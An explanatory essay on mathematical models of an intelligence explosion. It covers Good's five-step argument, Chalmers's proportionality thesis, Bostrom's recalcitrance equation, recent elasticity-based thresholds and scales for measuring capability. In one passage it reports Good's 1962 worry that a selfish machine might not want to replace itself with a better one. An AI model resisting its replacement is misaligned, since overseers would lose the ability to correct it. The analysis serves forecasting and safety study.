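# Mathematical models of an intelligence explosion: how to build one and how to judge it

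## What an intelligence explosion is and what a model of it consists of

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway rise in the capability of artificial intelligence, in which AI systems improve AI research, the research yields better AI systems, and the cycle repeats at increasing speed. This cycle is called recursive self-improvement, though usage varies. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for every case from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* uses it only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Ord's broader definition suits modelling better because the cycle can start to matter long before people stop contributing to it.

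### Good's argument

The version that people still quote comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few lines for it, which come apart into five steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
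3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines.
4. Each better machine could do the same in its turn.
5. Hence "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

In the fourth step, which Good left implicit and Ord states explicitly, the first system creates a second, which creates a third, each better at AI research than its maker.

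The third step follows almost by definition. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is better at design than people are, so it should be able to design a machine better than itself, unless nothing better is possible. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good considered a ceiling that would keep machines below gifted humans and judged it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. He also worried that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

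The problem is the move from step four to step five. Good doesn't say how large each improvement is or how long each round takes, and a series of ever smaller improvements can add up to very little. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute Good's "unquestionably" because ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and because some input other than intelligence may slow the loop. An editor's note in Good's 1962 essay had already made a point similar to the first, that some scientific problems might take even a very good artificial intelligence a very long time to solve.

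Step four is also weaker for real systems than for Good's imaginary one. His machine surpasses people at everything, so it surpasses them at improving machines. Real AI systems are uneven, and one that surpasses people at many tasks may not surpass them at that one. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI agents, distinguishes the agent that does the tasks from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates and selects changes to it. A system can make steady progress, producing better agents round after round, while its improver stays the same and so gets no better at making improvements.

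Good's dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. The five steps don't depend on the date. They lack quantities, which a mathematical model adds.

### The parts of a model

A savings account has all the parts of a mathematical model. The *variable* is the quantity that changes, here the balance. The *rule* determines how it changes, here by adding a fixed percentage of the balance each year. The *parameters* are the numbers in the rule, here an interest rate of 5%. The model also needs a starting balance, say 100. The *solution* gives the balance at any later time, which is 100 × 1.05<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years.

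The *growth rate* is the change over a period divided by the level at its start, 5% a year in this case. The *doubling time* is how long the variable takes to double, about 14 years at 5%. Growth at a constant percentage rate is *exponential*. The additions get bigger (5 in the first year, about 35 in the forty-first), while the growth rate and the doubling time stay the same. Exponential growth is the neutral case in this literature, although in everyday speech "exponential" means something like "explosive". The debate is over whether AI progress will be faster or slower than exponential.

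The same arithmetic works for AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Software efficiency therefore grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year, doubling about every nine months. This growth is very fast, but it is still only exponential if the rate stays constant.

Suppose instead that a bank pays an interest rate proportional to the balance, 5% at 100, 10% at 200 and 20% at 400, and credits it continuously. The first doubling takes 10 years, the second 5 and the third two and a half, and at year 20 the formula gives an infinite balance. The starting balance and interest rate are the same as before, so the difference comes entirely from letting the balance affect its own growth rate. The model stops describing the bank well before year 20, because the bank runs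 out of money and the rule doesn't account for that.

So two people who disagree about an intelligence explosion may accept the same rule but dispute its parameters, or they may dispute the rule itself. Better measurements of the parameters would do little to resolve the second kind of disagreement.

### Three claims under one name

Writers use "intelligence explosion" for at least three claims of very different strength.

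The mildest reading is that AI makes progress *faster*. Good's 1962 essay predicted an "explosive development in science", and a note explains "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". On this reading, a single large jump in speed would count as an explosion. Ord gives an example in which AI research runs at ten times its human-only pace. Each year then brings a decade's worth of progress, but the shape of the curve does not change.

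*Self-sustaining acceleration* is the stronger claim that the growth rate itself keeps rising even with a fixed supply of people and chips. The supply has to be held fixed because AI companies keep buying more chips, and acceleration that comes from those purchases is not evidence about the loop. Self-sustaining acceleration can also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" when AI helps with some parts of research but not others.

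The strongest claim is a *finite-time singularity*, in which the variable goes to infinity at a definite date, as the peculiar bank balance does. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the name "intelligence explosion" for this case. In a model, "singularity" means only a vertical asymptote on a graph, but earlier writers used the word more loosely. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes a recollection of the mathematician John von Neumann talking about ever-accelerating technology and some "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity; they expect the model to fit for a while and then break down.

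The table below compares the three claims by their doubling times. The last row follows a toy model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, described in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and then AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of doubling it. Each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long: two years, one year, six months, and so on. In the model, speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. The other rows are illustrations that also start with a doubling time of two years.

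| Claim | Time that successive doublings take | 10 doublings | 100 doublings | 1,000 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 2 years each | 20 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| Faster progress (tenfold) | 2.4 months each | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |
| Acceleration without a singularity | 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months … | 5.9 years | 10.4 years | 15 years |
| Finite-time singularity | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months … | just under 4 years | under 4 years | under 4 years |

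The plain tenfold speed-up reaches ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, before the mathematically stronger forms of growth do. They overtake it only at higher levels, which a real system may never reach. Even if a singularity is impossible, then, that is no reason to relax. Ord, who argues that singularities are harder to get than recent models suggest, also warns that a mere speed-up could be dangerous.

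The last two rows also agree for the first two doublings and differ by only two months on the third, so it would be hard to tell them apart from early data. Both are *super-exponential*, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises without limit and the curve eventually overtakes every exponential. Growth can also accelerate without being super-exponential. If the growth rate climbs from 30% a year towards 60% and settles there, growth accelerates throughout the climb but ends up as a faster exponential.

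Intelligence explosions can also be classified by what the AI improves. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes an explosion driven by software improvements alone from one that also needs better chip technology and one that needs AI-driven chip production as well. Each type could take any of the shapes in the table.

### Inputs that replace or hold up one another

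AI progress has several inputs, including researchers, AI systems and computing power for experiments, and a model has to express how much each one affects progress. The usual measure is the *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more researchers make progress 0.5% faster, the elasticity is 0.5, and if it stays at 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress about 41% faster. Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes. If 1% better software raises research effort by 0.6%, and 1% more effort speeds up progress by 0.5%, then 1% better software speeds up progress by 0.3%. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities around it.

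Inputs differ in how well they can replace each other. Two inputs are *substitutes* if more of one makes up for less of the other, as when an AI system writes code in place of a programmer. They are *complements* if each needs the other, as with writing code and checking it. When Anthropic's staff began to produce much more code with AI, human code review became a new bottleneck. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, a pattern computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

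Suppose a job takes 100 hours, 80 for writing code and 20 for review. AI that writes code ten times faster cuts the job to 28 hours, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even infinitely fast writing would leave the 20 hours of review, so the speed-up can never exceed five. The elasticity also falls as writing gets faster. At the start, 1% faster writing makes the whole job about 0.8% faster, but after the tenfold gain, another 1% makes it only about 0.3% faster. When tasks are complements, as these are, the elasticity changes as the feedback loop proceeds, which makes it hard to extrapolate from today's measurements.

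Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input replaces another. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits output, however plentiful the others become. Much of the dispute over intelligence explosions is about whether computing power for experiments is a scarce input of this kind.

### Where the models come from, and why they matter now

The first models came from computer scientists. Solomonoff published his in 1985, and the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999 and 2003) and the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) wrote equations of the same kind. Moravec showed that a runaway can happen even if computing speed was not growing exponentially beforehand. Ord notes that this work stayed little known, and most current models come from economics. Charles Jones (1995) built a theory of growth in which new ideas get harder to find, so that a fixed number of researchers cannot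 keep technology growing even at a constant rate. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) then asked under what conditions automation by AI could make growth accelerate or explode, and Tom Davidson (2023) built an early formal model of AI takeoff around computing power. The papers of 2025 and 2026, by Davidson with Daniel Eth, Thomas Houlden and others, by Cunningham and colleagues, and by Ord, mostly start from Charles Jones's equation. Many of them make one change to it. They treat the researchers as software, as Solomonoff and Moravec had done decades earlier, so the number of researchers grows as the software improves.

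For most of that time the loop was a thought experiment, but part of it now runs. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues relay that the share of OpenAI's research computing used to run AI models on in-house coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. In a study that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in about a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

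The overall speedup in research from AI is much harder to measure than the share of code AI writes. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger.

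## Deciding what mathematics adds to the verbal argument

Simple arithmetic is enough to test Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs one that is 10% better than itself, that machine designs one that is 5% better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine improves on its maker, as Good's argument requires, and the improvement never stops. Yet the total improvement is 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, which levels off at about 1.214. The gain is 20.6% after five new machines, 21.3% after ten, and never more than 21.4%.

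The philosopher David Chalmers gave this series of percentages as one way the argument might fail (Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*). Part of Good's conclusion would still hold, since the first ultraintelligent machine already leaves human intelligence far behind. Whether an explosion follows depends on numbers, and the nearest Good came to giving one was his guess that, if someone could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, spending twice as much would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. We can't infer from this guess how much the tenth machine would improve on the ninth.

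The result is very sensitive to how fast the gains shrink:

| Each gain, compared with the one before | First three gains | Total improvement, however many machines |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 1.21 times |
| 90% as large | 10%, 9%, 8.1% | 2.65 times |
| 99% as large | 10%, 9.9%, 9.8% | about 17,000 times |
| The same | 10%, 10%, 10% | no limit |

The phrase "diminishing returns" fits the first three rows equally well, although their outcomes range from disappointing to world-changing. Shrinking gains can also accumulate without limit, as they do if the *n*th machine adds 10/*n* per cent (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on). But it then takes about 620 machines to double the starting level and about six billion to multiply it by ten.

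### The premise that Chalmers supplied

*The Singularity* is a good example of what careful verbal argument can do. Chalmers calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's explosion, and Chalmers identified the assumption it depends on, which he named the *proportionality thesis*: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

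The thesis implies that gains compound. Let *G* be any ability that a system can pass on to the systems it designs, such as programming skill. Suppose people can build a machine with 1.1 times their own *G*. The thesis then implies that the best machine this one can design is at least 1.1 times as good as the best that people can design. So the second machine has at least 1.1 × 1.1 times the human level, and the third at least 1.1<sup>3</sup> times. A hundredfold gain takes at most 49 generations. The thesis fails at the first step in the series that stops at 21.4%, because the first machine is 10% better than its maker, but the best machine it can design is only 5% better than the best its maker could design.

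Chalmers also saw that the thesis depends on the scale used to measure ability. If successive systems have abilities of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, each is ten times as able as the last. On a logarithmic scale the same abilities are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the proportionate gains shrink from 100% to 50% to 33%. He replied that the argument needs only a measure that agrees well enough with the intuitive idea of intelligence. That is a reasonable stipulation, but the argument then depends heavily on an intuition about machines that nobody has observed.

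Chalmers's defence of the thesis is thin. He argues that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person designs nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, answers that this is a single observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, whereas the thesis has to hold at every step of a long sequence. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both objections seem right. Chalmers himself thought diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle".

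Chalmers's analysis did make opponents specify where they disagree. They can deny that any ability reinforces itself in this way, deny that increasing such an ability would also increase the other abilities people care about, or expect something to prevent its use. Chalmers thought the last of these was the most likely, mainly because people or machines might choose not to build the next system, a choice that growth equations usually leave out.

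The derivation also doesn't include time. To get from "eventually" to "soon", Chalmers added a separate premise that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

### Bostrom's fraction as an equation

Time enters with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Thorstad sets it out, Bostrom's formula is a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

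*Optimization power* is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. *Recalcitrance* is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Dividing the first by the second gives the speed of progress almost by definition. The formula becomes a claim about the world only when someone specifies how the two quantities change as the system improves.

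Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, a blog post, took that step. Write *I* for intelligence and *R*(*I*) for recalcitrance at that level. Once the system does nearly all the work on itself, Hoffman follows Bostrom in setting optimization power equal to *I*, which gives

d*I*/d*t* = *A* · *I* / *R*(*I*)

where *A* is a constant. Everything now hangs on *R*. The table starts each case at *I* = 1 with growth of 10% a year.

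| Recalcitrance | Equation | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to *I* | d*I*/d*t* = 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Constant | d*I*/d*t* = 0.1 *I* | 1.65 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| Falls as 1/*I* | d*I*/d*t* = 0.1 *I*² | 2 | 10 | infinite since year 10 |

People relying on intuition tend to miss the case in the first row, where progress is linear even though the loop is fully closed and the system puts all its growing intelligence into improving itself.

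Bostrom used the last row for his explosive case. Thorstad reports that in Bostrom's version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom argued from past progress that recalcitrance could fall this way. Suppose that roughly constant effort has been doubling a system's capacity every 18 months, about the pace of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) combined with better software. Since a doubling adds 100 units at a capacity of 100 and 1,000 units at a capacity of 1,000, the same effort adds ten times as many units at ten times the level. Recalcitrance therefore falls as 1/*I*.

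Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant. He cites the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), who found that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that hardware recalcitrance has been rising, and that Bostrom's model would therefore not produce even exponential growth. Hoffman also doubts that the effort was constant, and notes that Bostrom conceded this in a footnote.

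This conclusion is wrong for hardware, and the equation makes the mistake easy to find. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as effort per *unit*, but the quantity that rose 18-fold was effort per *doubling*. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million, so if effort rose 18-fold over that time, the effort per additional transistor *fell* by a factor of about 165,000. With that correction, the last row of the table has *I* to the power 1.8 instead of *I*², and *I* still reaches infinity at a finite date.

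Thorstad's better objection is that transistors are not intelligence. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Measured per transistor, recalcitrance fell hugely. But if intelligence rises by one step each time the number of transistors doubles, recalcitrance per step did rise 18-fold, so the direction of the change depends on the unit.

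Changing the unit of intelligence cannot change what happens in the world, so the assumption that optimization power equals *I* has to change with the unit. A computer with twice the transistors may do twice the research whether we score it as twice as intelligent or as one step up. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying how strongly capability responds to better algorithms by how strongly research effort responds to capability. Changing the capability scale raises one response and lowers the other, leaving their product the same, which seems hard to discover through verbal argument alone.

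### What modellers hope to gain

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of "singularity" in use and a wide range of equations for them. He advised against taking any of the models too literally. He thought they were useful because they make assumptions explicit, and that their predictions may matter less than how the outcome changes when an assumption changes. Bostrom's fraction supports this view, because Hoffman and Thorstad both used it to find the sentence about constant effort on which the explosion depended, though neither learned from it when the explosion would happen.

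A model can also shrink a sprawling argument to a few quantities. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposed to do this for the whole debate by asking about the returns on *cognitive reinvestment*: how much extra intelligence a system gets by spending its intelligence on improving itself. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Below 1 the reaction dies away, and above 1 it grows. Yudkowsky sorted the positions on AI in the same way:

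- In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Suppose the return on an amount of work is only its logarithm. Then 1,000 units of work return 6.908 units, adding these to the work raises the return to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. AI gradually takes over more of the work in a world economy that was already growing exponentially, and growth speeds up over a period that leaves people some chance to react.
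- In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the returns come back quickly, because the system can rewrite its own software without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

The reactor also shows that *k* alone doesn't determine how fast a reaction grows. Fermi's *k* was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was slow because 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, and without them *k* was below 1. If *k* had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this beforehand because he understood the mechanism, and he could not have learned it by extending the line on the recorder. Yudkowsky says explicitly that nobody understands intelligence the way Fermi understood uranium. He hoped to answer coarser questions, such as whether *k* exceeds 1, and wanted each side to write down its curve of returns and state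 which observations would refute it.

Cunningham and colleagues have since come close to carrying out that programme. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three elasticities exceeds 1. These are the return to research, the response of capability to algorithms, and the response of research effort to capability. The units of the last two cancel. They set the return to research at about 1 and, using a published index of AI capability, the response of capability to algorithms at about 6.5. They cannot look up the third, but it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research productivity for each point on the index. Engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold uplift after a rise of 16 points, or about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is too high. Someone who believes that self-sustaining acceleration has begun can now dispute a specific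 number.

The same exercise yields a list of things to measure. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research budgets between people and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Where an experiment would cost too much, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would give a rough idea of whether computing power is the bottleneck.

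Models sometimes also contradict what seems obvious. Sandberg describes a growth model in which knowledge and capital each help to produce more of both. Neither could sustain an acceleration if the other stayed fixed, but together they can produce a finite-time singularity, even with a constant population. Someone who ruled out each feedback loop separately would miss this. He also models an apparent explosion without any acceleration. If machine intelligence rises linearly but people notice differences near the human level much more than differences far below it, they will see no progress for a long time and then a sudden leap.

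None of these uses requires a forecast. In *Why Model?* (2008), Joshua Epstein made the same point about models in general, listing explaining, guiding data collection and bounding the plausible outcomes among the reasons to build one. He also argued that anyone who imagines how events will unfold is already running a model with hidden assumptions. That seems true of Good, whose claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow holds only if the gains don't shrink too fast.

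### Equations that restate the author's beliefs

The opposing case is that symbols can lend authority to a conclusion the author chose beforehand. The economist Paul Romer (2015) coined the word "mathiness" for a style of growth theory in which the mathematics is so loosely tied to the words around it that a reader cannot tell what has been proved from what has only been asserted. Romer was writing about academic economics and did not object to mathematics itself, but his description fits Bostrom's use of Moore's law well. Bostrom uses the same symbol for the capacity of a chip on one line and the intelligence of a machine on another.

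Assumptions can also rule an explosion out. Sandberg found that published growth models usually avoid explosive growth through the choice of equation. In one case, the authors considered a history of knowledge plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite at a finite date and never starts from zero at a finite date. They then considered equations in which knowledge increases at a rate proportional to a power of its current level. A power above 1 breaks the first rule and a power below 1 breaks the second, which leaves only a power of exactly 1, or exponential growth. The algebra is correct, but the two rules had already excluded every other outcome. Sandberg replied, much as Ord does, that a model does not have to hold for all time.

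A subtler worry is that modellers keep only the parts of a problem that they know how to write as equations. Almost every model in this field reduces intelligence to one number, and Sandberg considered the intelligence explosion the hardest kind of singularity to model because it seems to require some grasp of minds beyond the human level. Cunningham and colleagues concede that the way people, AI systems and experiments combine into progress depends on differences between human and artificial minds that nobody understands well. They get around this by measuring the overall response without knowing what produces it. This works for the present but is less help for predicting how the response will change, which a forecast needs to do.

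Mathematical models can also mislead by being too precise. A model can give a date to the month even when its inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten, and critics have made this complaint about at least one published forecast.

### Arguing against an explosion without a model

Thorstad argues largely in words, so his paper is a useful test of how far a verbal argument can go. He gives five reasons to doubt the strong claim that accelerating growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

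1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after inflation.
3. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole, as in Amdahl's law. In his example one-tenth of a process cannot speed up, which limits the gain to tenfold.
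4. Growth runs into physical limits, such as the heat that a chip can bear and the size of an atom.
5. Exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance at chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks.

The argument that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence doesn't require a model, and it has some force. Rapid growth usually ends. World population, for example, grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and forecasters now expect it to level off. Someone who predicts that AI will be different should give a reason. But the argument only sets a starting probability, and people with different starting probabilities will disagree about how much evidence is enough.

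The other reasons all describe forces that slow growth, but whether they prevent an explosion depends on how strong they are. Thorstad acknowledges that some models with explosive results already include the rising difficulty of research. Even a mild rise compounds over many rounds, as he says, but so does the research effort that AI systems add, and a list of obstacles cannot determine which compounds faster. His bottleneck example still permits a tenfold speed-up. Most of his physical limits concern chips, but Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a loop that runs on a constant stock of hardware, where limits on making better chips do not settle the question.

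Thorstad's argument from performance is his most interesting, but it is now dated. He invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. One candidate now is the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes with a 50% success rate, and it has been doubling every few months. Thorstad could fairly answer that a chess rating and a time horizon are different scales and that neither is obviously intelligence. That answer would return him to the problem of units, which neither he nor Bostrom solved with verbal argument alone.

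Thorstad shows that Chalmers and Bostrom had not established their conclusions. To support his stronger view, that the hypothesis is improbable, he would need magnitudes that neither he nor they had.

### When a model deserves more weight

Four questions help to decide whether to trust a formal model over a verbal argument on the same point.

1. *Does the disagreement turn on an amount?* Whether shrinking gains add up to 21% or to a factor of 17,000 is a matter for arithmetic. Whether governments will allow the research is not, and an equation adds little there.
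2. *Could the model have given the opposite answer?* The growth model that permitted only exponential growth could not have. Hoffman's equation can, because its result changes with the recalcitrance that goes in.
3. *Does the answer survive a change of units, or another curve that fits the same data?* Bostrom's calculation fails here.
4. *Can someone measure the deciding quantity without first accepting the conclusion?* The measurement can be rough, so long as it is good enough to tell which side of the threshold the world is on.

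A model that fails any of these tests may still help to find a hidden assumption, but its conclusion deserves no more trust than the same conclusion in plain words. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues passes the first two. It handles units well, though they admit that the form of the model may be wrong. It is shaky on measurement. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithms and research inputs both seemed to be tripling every year, but they did not know how the companies divide their spending. If the return were 2, the threshold would drop from 15% to about 8%, and the reported 9% would be above it. The calculation is still a better guide to what matters than the verbal argument's "unquestionably", but its result should be treated as tentative until someone measures the return to research better.

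## Choosing what the capability variable measures

A model of an intelligence explosion tracks the growth of some quantity, usually written *A*, and the modeller has to decide what *A* stands for. Bostrom's calculation went wrong by treating transistors as units of intelligence. Ord explains why nobody can measure intelligence itself yet. Researchers don't agree on what intelligence is. Most use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and count how many tasks an AI system gets right. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills, so if two systems had the same score, the one that needed less data and computing power would be more intelligent. Even if everyone accepted the same ranking of AI systems, it wouldn't show how far apart they are in intelligence.

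### Why ranking is easier than measuring

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, uses temperature to explain which comparisons a scale allows. Equal steps in degrees Celsius are equal amounts of warming, whether from 10°C to 20°C or from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. "Twice as much" makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, such as kelvins or kilograms. A growth rate also needs a true zero, because it is a percentage of the current level.

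Benchmark scores can rank systems by capability without measuring how far apart they are. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are 50% better. Scores give the right ranking as long as they rise with ability, but they show how much better someone is only if they rise in proportion to it, and nothing guarantees that. The next ten percentage points on a benchmark may take far more ability than the last ten, or far less.

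Chess ratings do better, because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning, but they still leave a choice of scale. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, ignoring draws, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. Suppose a chess program starts level with an opponent who never improves, and gains 120 points every year. Its rating rises in a straight line, while its odds of winning double each year and reach about a thousand to one after ten years. Elo points are a logarithm of a player's underlying strength, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in strength. One of Thorstad's reasons for doubting an explosion was that exponentially more computing power had brought at best linear gains at chess, but those gains are exponential when measured in odds instead of Elo points.

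Odds may not be the better measure. Lewis points out that the best chess programs would never lose to a person, which makes them infinitely better by that standard, although much of their advantage comes from never making a clear mistake.

### What a change of scale leaves alone

Ord shows that if *A* goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm goes to infinity on the same date. In the earlier equation, growth starts at 10% a year and intelligence becomes infinite at year 10. Intelligence reaches 10 at year 9, 100 at year 9.9 and 1,000 at year 9.99. Its base-10 logarithm is only 1, 2 and 3 at those times, but it also passes every number before year 10. A new scale relabels the levels without changing when the system reaches them, and a singularity exists exactly when the times needed to get from each level to the next add up to a finite total.

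Acceleration is less robust to a change of scale. A quantity that goes 10, 100, 10,000, 100,000,000 in successive years grows super-exponentially. Its logarithm goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which is ordinary exponential growth, and taking the logarithm again gives a straight line. This makes models harder to test, because early data can show acceleration only on a chosen scale, and the singularity, which doesn't depend on the scale, is very hard to infer from early data.

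Ord's result holds only between measures that grow without limit together. Engineers often measure a machine by the average time between failures. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of making a mistake in any hour of work, and this chance falls by two percentage points a year:

| Year | Chance of an hour without a mistake | Average hours between mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
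| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The right-hand column has a finite-time singularity at year 5, even though the middle column only rises steadily to 100%, which is possible. Ord calls this a *coordinate singularity*, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of scale. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at the edge of the hole, and physicists took decades to establish that it would vanish in other coordinates.

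Real systems rarely become perfectly reliable, but the example matters because METR's time horizon is a similar measure. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the sort of task in the test, however long the task, but it might still be uncreative or slow to learn. Ord adds that the time horizon measures duration rather than speed, so its growth alone gives little reason to expect each turn of the feedback loop to become much faster.

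### Capability indices and time horizons

The two most popular measures of general progress are the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, and the time horizon. The index combines many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method, which gives every AI model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. It then assumes that

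score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above that scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. Ho and colleagues looked for the values that best fit 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Since the models overlap in the tests they have taken, the method can compare an old model with a new one even if no single benchmark suits both.

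Only the difference between *C* and *D* affects a score, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, and a statement such as "10% higher on the index" has no meaning. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI.

The gaps between models are also less certain than they look, because they depend on the assumed S-curve. Lewis worries most about how the benchmarks change, since people design new ones to tell the latest models apart. If AI were accelerating, but each new benchmark spanned a wider range of ability than the last, the scores could still suggest steady progress. The method can detect this only by assuming that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark. It also reduces each model to one number, which hides differences in what models are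 good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their index values predicted, and lower on one that involves images.

Time horizons have a more intuitive unit, the time skilled people take to complete a task. METR fits a curve to how an AI system's chance of success at software tasks falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Task length doesn't depend on how long the AI system takes.

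Ho and colleagues found that the two measures are closely related. Their formula is time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 *C* − 4.58), with *C* on their original scale.

| Model | Capability *C* | Time horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 15 minutes |
| o1 (high setting) | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 (high setting) | 2.65 | 3 hours |

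Each increase of about a third of a unit in the index multiplies the time horizon by three or four. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so the index rises linearly while the time horizon grows exponentially. Lewis concludes that the two graphs show essentially the same trend on different vertical scales. He also warns against treating them as independent evidence, since both showed an acceleration in 2024 that might come from a shared flaw.

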